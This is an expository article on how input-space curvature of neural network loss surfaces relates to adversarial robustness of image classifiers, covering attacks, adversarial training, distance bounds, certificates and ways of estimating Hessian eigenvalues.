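# Dataset-wide curvature measures of neural network robustness

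## What adversarial robustness and input curvature are

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly changes its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "ship". Input curvature describes how sharply the network's error bends as the picture changes. Since about 2018, researchers have used curvature to explain why some networks resist attack and to train networks that do. Each curvature value applies to a single picture, but people usually want to describe the whole network, so they average the values over a dataset or summarise them in some other way.

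### Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would alter the label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

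To compare networks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow to an input. The size of a change is measured with a norm. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the total change can have a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm, and training a network to resist changes in one norm may not protect it in another.

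*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes two ways to score a classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change up to a fixed size. Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the label, which can be averaged over inputs. Nobody can compute either exactly for a large network, because finding the worst change is in general intractable, so in practice people run the strongest attack they have. If the attack misses something, the reported robust accuracy and distance are both too high.

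The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM): compute the direction in which the network's error grows, then move every pixel by the full budget that way,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $L$ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead, recomputing the direction each time and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD comes close to the best that any attack can do using gradients alone. They built their defence on it. Adversarial training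 attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly, so as to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and the outer expectation averages over the whole image distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tested, and their MNIST network kept more than 89%.

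### The loss as a function of the input

The loss rises as an image moves towards being misclassified, even before the predicted label jumps to another class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and it rises as the probability falls. Training treats the loss as a function of the weights $\theta$. Holding the weights and the correct label $y$ fixed while varying the image $x$ gives a function of the input, $\ell(x) = L(\theta, x, y)$. The graph of this function is called the input-space loss surface, and an attacker looks for changes to $x$ that increase the loss.

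Near an image $x$, a quadratic formula approximates the surface:

$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top} r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r.$$

Here $r$ is the change to the image, $g$ is the gradient (the slope in each input direction), and $H$ is the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes).

A one-dimensional example shows why curvature matters. Suppose the input is a single number and there are two classes, so the classifier errs once the loss passes log 2, about 0.69. Say the loss starts at 0.09, which leaves it 0.6 to climb, and the slope is 1. If the loss follows a straight line, the attacker has to move the input by 0.6. If it bends upward with a second derivative of 2.5, a move of 0.4 is enough, and with a second derivative of 20, a move of 0.2 is enough. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi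 and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a set of curves that share a starting height and slope and reach the error threshold sooner the more they bend. Zero curvature doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, because slope matters too. A straight loss with slope 6 reaches the threshold after a move of 0.1.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient has 3,072 entries and the Hessian is a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most upward-curving direction, and the sorted list of all the eigenvalues is the curvature profile.

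Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The class scores of such a network consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so their second derivative is zero everywhere except on the creases. Researchers therefore tend to compare slopes a small but finite distance apart, or to replace ReLU with a smooth activation. More fundamentally, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warned that a curved decision boundary (the border between two labels) need not be easier to attack than a flat one, because vulnerability depends on the boundary's distance from the input. Researchers have observed that directions of high curvature in neural networks also tend to be the vulnerable ones, but this doesn't follow from geometry alone.

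### Two surfaces with one name

"Loss landscape" can mean the surface over inputs just described, or the surface formed by holding the data fixed and varying the weights. The weight-space surface has one dimension per weight, often millions, and usually shows the loss averaged over a set of examples. A model then has one weight-space surface for a given dataset but a separate input-space surface for each image. An attacker who alters an image moves across the input-space surface without changing the weights.

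Papers have inferred robustness from the shape of the loss around both the weights and the input. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) plots the loss around the weights, along two random directions, and takes the flatter region as a sign of higher robust accuracy. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots it around a clean image, along the gradient and one random direction, and draws much the same conclusion. The two kinds of plot can look alike, so readers have to check the axes. Some papers state which kind of curvature they mean. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, notes that its Hessian is with respect to the input, unlike the traditional one over parameters.

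The word "curvature" can also mean different things. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks whose activation functions bent more or less sharply. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side of that range. This suggests that bending isn't always harmful, although they trained only one network per setting. But they varied the curvature of the activation function and explained the result with the Hessian over weights, so their finding doesn't show how curved the loss was around any image.

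The two surfaces are related, but flatness in weight space is at best partial evidence about attacks on inputs. In a linear model the input and the weights meet only as a product, so scaling the input by 5% has the same effect as scaling the weights by 5%, and a loss that barely reacts to one change barely reacts to the other. Nonlinear layers break this equivalence. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under some technical conditions, flatness in the weights of the penultimate layer guarantees a small region around each measured input where the loss changes little, but guarantees nothing beyond that region. In the paper's experiments, attacks tended to move images from sharp regions into flatter ones, where the network was confidently wrong.

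### The "too linear" hypothesis and its reversal

Early explanations of adversarial examples conflicted. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, and others attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in a 2015 conference paper that linearity was the cause.

Their argument starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who changes each of the $n$ inputs by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The maximum norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with $n$. With 3,072 inputs, an ε of 8/255 and an average weight of, say, 0.1, the total moves by almost 10, although no single pixel changes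 noticeably. They proposed that deep networks behave in the same way, because designers choose components that are close to linear to make training easier.

Their evidence was that a single straight step, which should often miss if networks were strongly nonlinear, usually succeeded. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a linear classifier and 89.4% on a deep network. Radial basis function networks, which respond only to inputs near particular points and are among the most nonlinear classifiers, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. This suggested that resisting attacks would require more nonlinear models.

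Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples and found that its loss became far less curved near the data. The attack results also show this change. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy against one-step FGSM but only 0.2% against twenty-step PGD. For more than a third of the images, a single step along the initial gradient failed to fool the network, but a series of steps that could change direction succeeded. After the extra training, the accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%, a much smaller gap, because additional steps gain little over a single step when the loss is nearly linear.

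Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, put a number on straightness. Their local linearity error is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\big|.$$

For CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD with only one or two steps, the error was on the order of 10. With four or more steps, it dropped to around 0.1. The networks trained with fewer steps looked robust against weak attacks but failed against strong ones. Their loss surfaces were so convoluted that the gradient pointed attacks in the wrong direction, although adversarial examples still existed. This is called gradient masking, and in this case high curvature accompanied robustness that was only apparent.

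Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) ran the most direct test of the linear explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They wrote an algorithm that cuts the line between two images into the exact stretches on which a piecewise-linear network is linear. The line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many stretches, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, implies only one. It also typically crossed more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Because neighbouring stretches could have almost the same slope, they also compared the slopes along the way with the slope at the start, and found an average error above 250%. Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer stretches. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer stretches causes robustness, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

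Linear classifiers are easy to fool because many small weights add up to a steep loss, and these findings don't refute that 2014 arithmetic. They do contradict the claim that ordinary deep networks are close to linear across the whole budget, and with it the expectation that robust networks would have to be less linear. A network whose loss is straight but steep is fragile. The robust networks in these experiments have a loss that is nearly straight around the data and also doesn't climb far within the budget.

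### One input, many inputs, the distribution

"This network is robust" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest claim concerns one input. Qin and colleagues call a network robust at $x$ if it predicts the same class for $x + \delta$ for every change $\delta$ within the budget. A claim about a dataset covers a list of inputs, and Walter and colleagues require the network to be robust at every one. A failure at one image out of 10,000 makes that claim false, while robust accuracy would still be 99.99% if the network also labelled the rest correctly. A claim about the model on its distribution is broader still, because it covers images that nobody has collected yet. The expectation in the adversarial training formula expresses this claim. No one can check every case, so one can only estimate robustness from a sample, assuming that future images come from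 the same source.

Curvature has the same three levels. The top eigenvalue at an image describes the surface around that image, the average over a test set describes that test set, and the expected value over the distribution would describe the model. These levels are easy to confuse. A plot around a single clean image may be accurate, but the image may be unusual, and readers can't tell that from the plot.

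The main reason to measure curvature over a whole dataset is to compare training methods, which a few hand-picked surfaces don't allow. Curvature also helps in interpreting robust accuracy, which depends on how good the attack was and which gradient masking can inflate. A large local linearity error across many images is a sign that this may have happened. However, the average can be low even when a small group of images sits on very sharply bent surfaces, and an attacker who can choose which image to alter will look for those.

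## How margin, slope and curvature bound the smallest harmful change

Images where the loss surface is equally curved can differ in risk, because an attacker also benefits from a steep surface and from starting close to the loss at which the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues combined curvature, slope and this margin in a theorem that bounds the adversarial distance from above and below. The theorem gives a reason to expect low curvature to go with robustness, but it relies on an approximation that can be wrong by a factor of 17 even for a very simple classifier.

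### The theorem and its proof

A two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss errs once the loss passes the threshold $t = \log 2$. The margin, $c = t - \ell(x)$, is the loss that the attacker still has to add. With more than two classes, a loss below $\log 2$ still guarantees the right label, but a higher loss guarantees a wrong one only once it passes the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.30 for ten classes.

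Now suppose that the quadratic formula for the loss around $x$ is exact. The smallest change that fools the classifier, $r^*$, is then the shortest $r$ for which

$$g^{\top} r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r \ge c.$$

Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$ and $u$ a corresponding unit eigenvector. The theorem assumes that $\nu \geq 0$.

The lower bound comes from assuming that an attacker can get the largest gain from slope and curvature at once. A change of length $\alpha$ gains at most $\|g\|\alpha$ from the slope, when it points along the gradient, and at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$ from the curvature, when it points along $u$. A single change can rarely point in both directions, but its total gain is never more than $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this sum equal to $c$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives a length below which no change succeeds.

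For the upper bound, it is enough to find one change that works. Move the image along $u$, in whichever of the two senses the loss slopes upward. After a distance $\alpha$ the loss has risen by $|g^{\top}u|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, and the classifier fails once this exceeds $c$. The smallest harmful change can't be longer than that. Both arguments end in the same quadratic equation for $\alpha$, with a different slope in each. For a slope $a$, the solution is

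$$D(a) = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 + 2\nu c} - a}{\nu}.$$

The smallest harmful change is therefore at least $D(\|g\|)$ long, which uses the whole slope, and at most $D(|g^{\top}u|)$, which uses only the slope along $u$. The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to the top eigenvector $u$, as it always is with a one-dimensional input. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, the gradient was much more closely aligned with the top eigenvector than a random direction would be, so the bounds are often fairly close.

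The theorem bounds the Euclidean norm of a change to the input, which also bounds the maximum norm, but much more loosely. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the largest change to any one value can be anything from 1/55 of the Euclidean norm to all of it.

### What the bounds look like in numbers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the bounds for $\|g\| = 1$, $c = 1$ and $|g^{\top}u| = 0.5$. (The two-class loss limits the margin $c$ to at most log 2, but a margin of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.) With $\nu = 1$, the lower bound is $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or 0.73, and the upper bound is $\sqrt{2.25} - 0.5$, or 1.00. With $\nu = 10$, the lower bound is $(\sqrt{21} - 1)/10$, or 0.36, and the upper bound is $(\sqrt{20.25} - 0.5)/10$, or 0.40. A tenfold rise in curvature cuts both bounds by half or a little more.

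The answer for the quadratic itself lies in between. Suppose the input has two dimensions, $\nu = 1$, and the surface doesn't bend in the second direction. The shortest successful change then has length 0.84. It points between the gradient and the top eigenvector, because the attacker gives up some slope to gain curvature.

The gap between the bounds narrows as curvature grows. For very large $\nu$, both approach $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which doesn't depend on the slope. As $\nu$ falls to zero, the lower bound tends to $c/\|g\|$, the distance at which a straight line of slope $\|g\|$ would reach the threshold, and the upper bound tends to $c/|g^{\top}u|$. In the example these limits are 1 and 2.

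The theorem also has a simplified version, which is easier to read but much weaker. Its lower bound is the straight-line distance $c/\|g\|$ multiplied by $1 - 2\nu c/\|g\|^2$, which is positive only when $\nu$ is below $\|g\|^2/2c$. In the example, this lower bound is −1 at $\nu = 1$ and −19 at $\nu = 10$, which is uninformative because a distance can't be negative. The upper bound, $c/|g^{\top}u|$, is 2 in the example for every value of $\nu$.

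In the full version, both bounds fall as $\nu$ rises if the slope and the margin stay the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state this condition, but it often fails in comparisons of real networks, because a change in training usually alters all three quantities.

Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, report measurements that partly separate slope from curvature. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset and measured slope and normalised curvature (the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient), averaged over test images. One version, built and trained for low curvature, had an average normalised curvature of 70, compared with 271 for the standard network, but its average slope was slightly higher, at 22.0 compared with 19.7. Its accuracy against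 PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 was only slightly higher, at 39.7% compared with 37.6%. A version trained with a penalty on slope had an average slope of 8.9 and an accuracy of 61.1%, although the penalty also lowered its normalised curvature, to 89.

Comparing two versions with similar slopes is a fairer test of curvature. When Srinivas and colleagues combined both treatments, the slope was 9.9 and the normalised curvature was 25. Accuracy was higher than with the slope penalty alone, by 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. The benefit should grow with the budget, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance. Still, these figures are averages over two training runs, and Srinivas and colleagues didn't match the networks' margins.

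### Where the quadratic formula fails

Even with margin, slope and curvature all measured correctly, the formula can give a badly wrong distance. A linear classifier with two classes is enough to show it. Its logit (the score that the final step turns into a probability) is $s$ times the input's signed distance $d$ from the decision boundary, where $s$ is a positive number. The loss of a correctly labelled input is

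$$\ell(d) = \log(1 + e^{-sd}).$$

Changing $s$ does not move the boundary from $d = 0$ or change the label of any input, so the adversarial distance for an input at $d = 1$ stays exactly 1. The loss curves only in the direction of the gradient, so the theorem's upper and lower bounds are equal.

| Scale $s$ | Margin $c$ | Slope | Second derivative | Normalised curvature | Distance from the quadratic formula | True distance |
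|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.238 | 0.420 | 1.76 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 4.97 | 2.68 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 1 |

At $s = 1$ the formula is off by 3%. At $s = 10$ it gives a distance more than 17 times too large, which makes the input look much safer than it is. The straight-line estimate $c/\|g\|$, which leaves out the curvature, is even less accurate: it gives 1.41 at $s = 1$ and about 1,527 at $s = 10$.

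The cause is that the loss curves very unevenly when the classifier is confident. At $s = 10$, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995, and the loss is almost flat around the input. The loss rises almost entirely near the boundary, where its second derivative reaches $s^2/4$, or 25, more than 5,000 times its value at the input. A quadratic fitted at the input doesn't capture this increase in curvature. The theorem still holds for the quadratic, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that the quadratic matches the loss only for sufficiently small changes. They also warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

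Curvature alone is also a poor guide to the smallest harmful change. The classifiers with $s = 1$ and $s = 10$ make identical decisions, but the one with $s = 10$ has a second derivative 43 times smaller and a normalised curvature nearly 14 times larger. Srinivas and colleagues chose normalised curvature because multiplying the loss by a constant leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the logits can still change it, because the loss is not proportional to them.

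The same can happen in a deep network, because multiplying all its class scores by a positive number never changes which score is highest. A difference in curvature between two networks may therefore reflect only how confident their predictions are. It indicates a difference in robustness only if the networks have similar slopes and margins and the quadratic approximation stays accurate up to the boundary.

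### From an approximation to a certificate

A robustness certificate is a proven lower bound on the adversarial distance: no smaller change can alter the label. The theorem's lower bound isn't a certificate, because it uses the curvature at $x$ alone, and the loss may bend more sharply a short distance away. It becomes one if a number $M$ that caps the curvature everywhere the attacker can reach takes the place of $\nu$. The loss then can't rise by more than $\|g\|\|r\| + \tfrac{1}{2}M\|r\|^2$, and no change shorter than

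$$\rho = \frac{2c}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2Mc}}$$

can use up the margin. This is the theorem's lower bound, rearranged, with $M$ in place of $\nu$. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, derives a bound of this form for changes to the features that enter a network's last layer, with a value of $M$ that follows from that layer's weights. For the linear classifier, $M$ is $s^2/4$. The guaranteed distance is then 0.97 at $s = 1$ and 0.24 at $s = 10$. Both are below the true value of 1, as they must be, but the second is only about a quarter of it.

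The slope term has to stay in the formula. Walter and colleagues used flatness in the penultimate layer to derive a guaranteed region around each training input, and they dropped the slope, arguing that training had reached a minimum of the loss. Opazo objects that only the average slope over the training set is zero at such a minimum.

His counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x = 1$. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best possible classifier gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, and the three slopes average to zero although none of them is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a class-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the curvature-only expression allows. According to the published formula, any change up to 0.030 should raise the loss by less than 0.0001, but this change of only 0.01 raises it by more.

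The numbers are small enough to check by hand, so the objection to the proof looks sound. Opazo also found that the missing slope term matters in trained networks. When he shifted the last layer's input features by 0.1% of their length in five CIFAR-10 classifiers, the slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term.

The curvature measured at $x$ can still be part of a certificate if something limits how fast it changes nearby. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, keep the slope and the top eigenvalue at the input and add a cubic term. For a change of length at most $\varepsilon$, the rise in the function is at most

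$$\|g\|\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(\nu, 0)\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}L\varepsilon^3,$$

where $L$ caps how fast the Hessian can change from one point to another. For the linear classifier this guarantees 0.99 at $s = 1$ and 0.35 at $s = 10$, better than the fixed cap $M$ in both cases. Their method for computing $L$ requires smooth activations, and they tested it on a small network that steers a simulated quadrotor drone, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. The extra information paid off there. To reach a given precision, their program had to split the input region into about 120,000 pieces, against 908,000 for a method that used only the slope and a cap on curvature. At a finer precision it still needed far fewer pieces, but the running times were nearly equal.

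It also helps to leave the loss out of the calculation. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses $f(x)$, the logit of the correct class minus that of a rival class, which is zero on the boundary between the two. For a linear classifier, $f$ has no curvature, and the paper's certificate is exactly 1 at every scale $s$. The failure in the table therefore comes from cross-entropy flattening out when the classifier is confident.

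For a deep network, $f$ is curved and the nearest point with $f = 0$ is hard to find, so Singla and Feizi instead minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x' - x\|^2 + \eta f(x')$ over all inputs $x'$. The second term is zero on the boundary, so for any $\eta$ the minimum is at most half the squared distance to the boundary. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $f$ lie between $m$ and $M$ everywhere, then for $\eta$ between $-1/M$ and $-1/m$ the squared distance curves upward enough to outweigh any downward curvature in $\eta f$. The sum is then convex, and ordinary optimisation finds its global minimum. The largest such minimum over this range of $\eta$ gives the certificate, which equals the exact distance if the minimiser lies on the boundary.

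The values $m$ and $M$ are hard to obtain. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi compute an upper bound on curvature by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, and this bound becomes very loose as layers are added. They trained sigmoid networks on MNIST in the ordinary way, and all of them classified about 98.4% of the digits correctly. The average certificate was 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. The four-layer certificate greatly understates that network's robustness, since CROWN, a certification method based on slopes, guaranteed an average of 0.195 for the same network. When Singla and Feizi added a penalty on the curvature bound during training, their certificate for four layers rose to 1.05.

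Unless otherwise stated, these guarantees rule out only changes to the class with the second-highest score, so a smaller change could in principle produce a third class. The method also requires smooth activations, except in a variant for two-layer ReLU networks.

Certification can work without curvature. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes certificates that use the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores and a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the network's outputs can change. Like $M$, this cap must hold at every input the attacker can reach. Srinivas and colleagues' proven bound on how much the loss can change also uses the largest normalised curvature over all inputs. They use the value at a single input only in the version they label a quadratic approximation.

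Measuring more images doesn't remove this requirement. Singla and Feizi also computed the top eigenvalue at MNIST test images and took the largest value for each pair of correct and rival classes. They used the result only as a lower bound on the network's maximum curvature, because the network may curve more sharply at unmeasured points.

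## Choosing a curvature measure and computing it at one input

Researchers use several formulas for the curvature around an input, and the choice can reverse a comparison between two networks. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, the network with a slope penalty had a lower average Hessian norm than the network built for low curvature (777 versus 1,144) but a higher normalised curvature (89 versus 70).

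Unlike weight-space sharpness, every measure in this section describes the function from images to loss, so it stays the same if the weights change but the network's outputs don't. But most of the measures depend on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every slope becomes 255 times smaller and every second derivative 65,025 times smaller, although the network and its robustness haven't changed. Two published curvature values are comparable only if both papers used the same pixel scale.

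### Multiplying the Hessian by a direction

The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, but most methods never compute them one by one. They use only the product $Hv$ for a chosen direction $v$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along $v$. If $v$ has length 1, then $v^{\top}Hv$ is the curvature along $v$.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, can produce this product without approximation. The program computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the image, multiplies it by $v$ to get the single number $g^{\top}v$, and differentiates that number with respect to the image once more:

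$$Hv = \nabla_x\big(g(x)^{\top}v\big).$$

*Taming Curvature* (2026) applies the same procedure to the weights of transformers and puts the compute required at roughly two backward passes, the passes that calculate gradients in ordinary training. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* includes code that does this for CIFAR images.

The alternative is a finite difference. Compute the gradient at the image, compute it again a distance $h$ away along $v$, and divide the change by $h$:

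$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hv) - \nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

This needs no second derivatives, and the gradient at $x$ can serve for every direction.

For a smooth function, this one-sided formula approximates the true second derivative with an error that shrinks in proportion to $h$. A centred version, which compares the gradients at $x+hv$ and $x-hv$, has an error that shrinks with the square of $h$. But rounding errors in the gradient are divided by $h$, so below some point a smaller $h$ makes the estimate worse. A gradient error of one millionth becomes 0.001 when $h$ is 0.001 and 0.1 when $h$ is 0.00001. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes an attack that extracts information about a network from its outputs alone. The attack has to take differences of output values twice and divide by $h^2$, so rounding errors grow even faster as $h$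 shrinks.

### Finding the top eigenvalue

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by multiplying a vector by the Hessian again and again. Start with any vector $v_0$ of length 1, then repeat

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{Hv_t}{\|Hv_t\|}, \qquad \text{estimate}_t = v_t^{\top}Hv_t.$$

A two-by-two matrix is enough to follow the steps. Let $H$ have the rows (4, 1) and (1, 3), and start from (1, 0).

1. The product $Hv_0$ is (4, 1), and the estimate is 4.
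2. Rescaling (4, 1) to length 1 and multiplying again gives an estimate of 75/17, or 4.41.
3. The next direction is that of (17, 7), and the estimate is 1541/338, or 4.56.

The true top eigenvalue is $(7+\sqrt5)/2$, or about 4.62, and a fourth product would give 4.60. The other eigenvalue is 2.38, so each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the top eigenvector by 4.62 and the rest by only 2.38. This turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close in size.

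Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. If the eigenvalues are 3 and −5, it converges to −5, the strongest downward curvature, but the theorem on the smallest harmful change uses the largest eigenvalue, 3. Adding 5 to every diagonal entry of the matrix changes the eigenvalues to 8 and 0. Power iteration then converges to 8, and subtracting 5 gives 3.

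The number of steps also depends on the starting vector. *Taming Curvature* points out that a random start in $d$ dimensions overlaps with the top eigenvector by only about $1/\sqrt d$, so it needs many steps. For a CIFAR-10 image this overlap is about 0.02. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which measures curvature over the weights of vision-language models, uses 50 steps. For curvature over inputs, starting from the gradient should take fewer steps, because the gradient overlaps more with the top eigenvector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this overlap at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found an average of 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Adding a little random noise to the gradient guards against the case where the two vectors are perpendicular.

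The Lanczos algorithm extracts more information than power iteration from the same number of products with $H$, because it keeps every vector instead of only the latest. At each step it multiplies the newest vector by $H$, subtracts the parts that lie along the earlier vectors, and rescales what is left to length 1. The numbers it records form a small matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it, and its eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $H$. In the two-by-two example, Lanczos finds the exact answer after two products. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* runs it for ten steps on 3,072-dimensional CIFAR inputs. This gives at most ten eigenvalue estimates, and usually only the most extreme are accurate, so they can't replace the full curvature profile.

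The top eigenvalue is the right quantity for a worst-case question about Euclidean changes, because no direction curves upward more. It doesn't measure the curvature in the other 3,071 directions. A network with one eigenvalue of 10 has the same top eigenvalue as a network with fifty eigenvalues of 10, but an attacker can exploit the curvature in many more directions in the second network.

### Trace and Frobenius norm

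Two sums include every direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \sum_i \lambda_i, \qquad \|H\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For the example matrix these are 7 and $\sqrt{27}$, or 5.20.

Random vectors give estimates of both sums without requiring any eigenvalue. If the entries of $z$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $z^{\top}Hz$ is the trace and the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ is the squared Frobenius norm. For the example matrix, if each entry of $z$ is +1 or −1 at random, $z^{\top}Hz$ is 9 when the two signs agree and 5 when they differ, so its average is 7. In the same two cases, $\|Hz\|^2$ is 41 and 13, so its average is 27.

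The trace can hide large curvature because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. A surface that bends up with curvature 10 in one direction and down with curvature 10 in another has a trace of zero, the same as a flat surface. Yu and colleagues, who studied the Hessian over weights, rejected the trace for this reason and used squared diagonal entries instead. The Frobenius norm also avoids cancellation, but it doesn't distinguish upward bends, which help an attacker, from downward ones.

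The Frobenius norm can also be the same for very different surfaces. It is 10 for a Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10, and also for one whose 3,072 eigenvalues are all 0.18, although the second Hessian's maximum curvature is 55 times smaller. The norm is never smaller than the largest absolute eigenvalue, so it can serve as a conservative estimate of that eigenvalue. *The Geometry of Robustness* divides the norm by $\sqrt d$ to get the root-mean-square eigenvalue, a measure of typical curvature, which would be 0.18 in both cases.

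The number of random vectors needed depends on the eigenvalues. With Gaussian vectors, the variance of $\|Hz\|^2$ is $2\sum_i\lambda_i^4$. If one eigenvalue dominates, each sample has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over 100 vectors, which in that worst case leaves an error of about 14% in the squared norm and 7% in the norm itself. This is accurate enough to detect a halving of curvature at one image, but not a change of a few per cent.

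### ReLU networks and the step size

The choice of $h$ matters most for ReLU networks, because the gradient of their logits changes only in jumps, at the kinks where a unit switches on or off. When an attack crosses many kinks, the gradient changes a lot, but a second derivative at the starting image doesn't capture that change.

The function $\max(0, x)$ has gradient 0 at $x = -0.1$. With $h = 0.01$, the finite difference compares this gradient with the one at $-0.09$, which is also 0, so the estimated curvature is 0. With $h = 0.5$, the second gradient is taken at 0.4, where it is 1, so the estimate is $(1-0)/0.5 = 2$. Each estimate is right for its own scale, because an attacker can reach the kink at $x = 0$ by moving $x$ up to 0.5 but not by moving it only 0.01.

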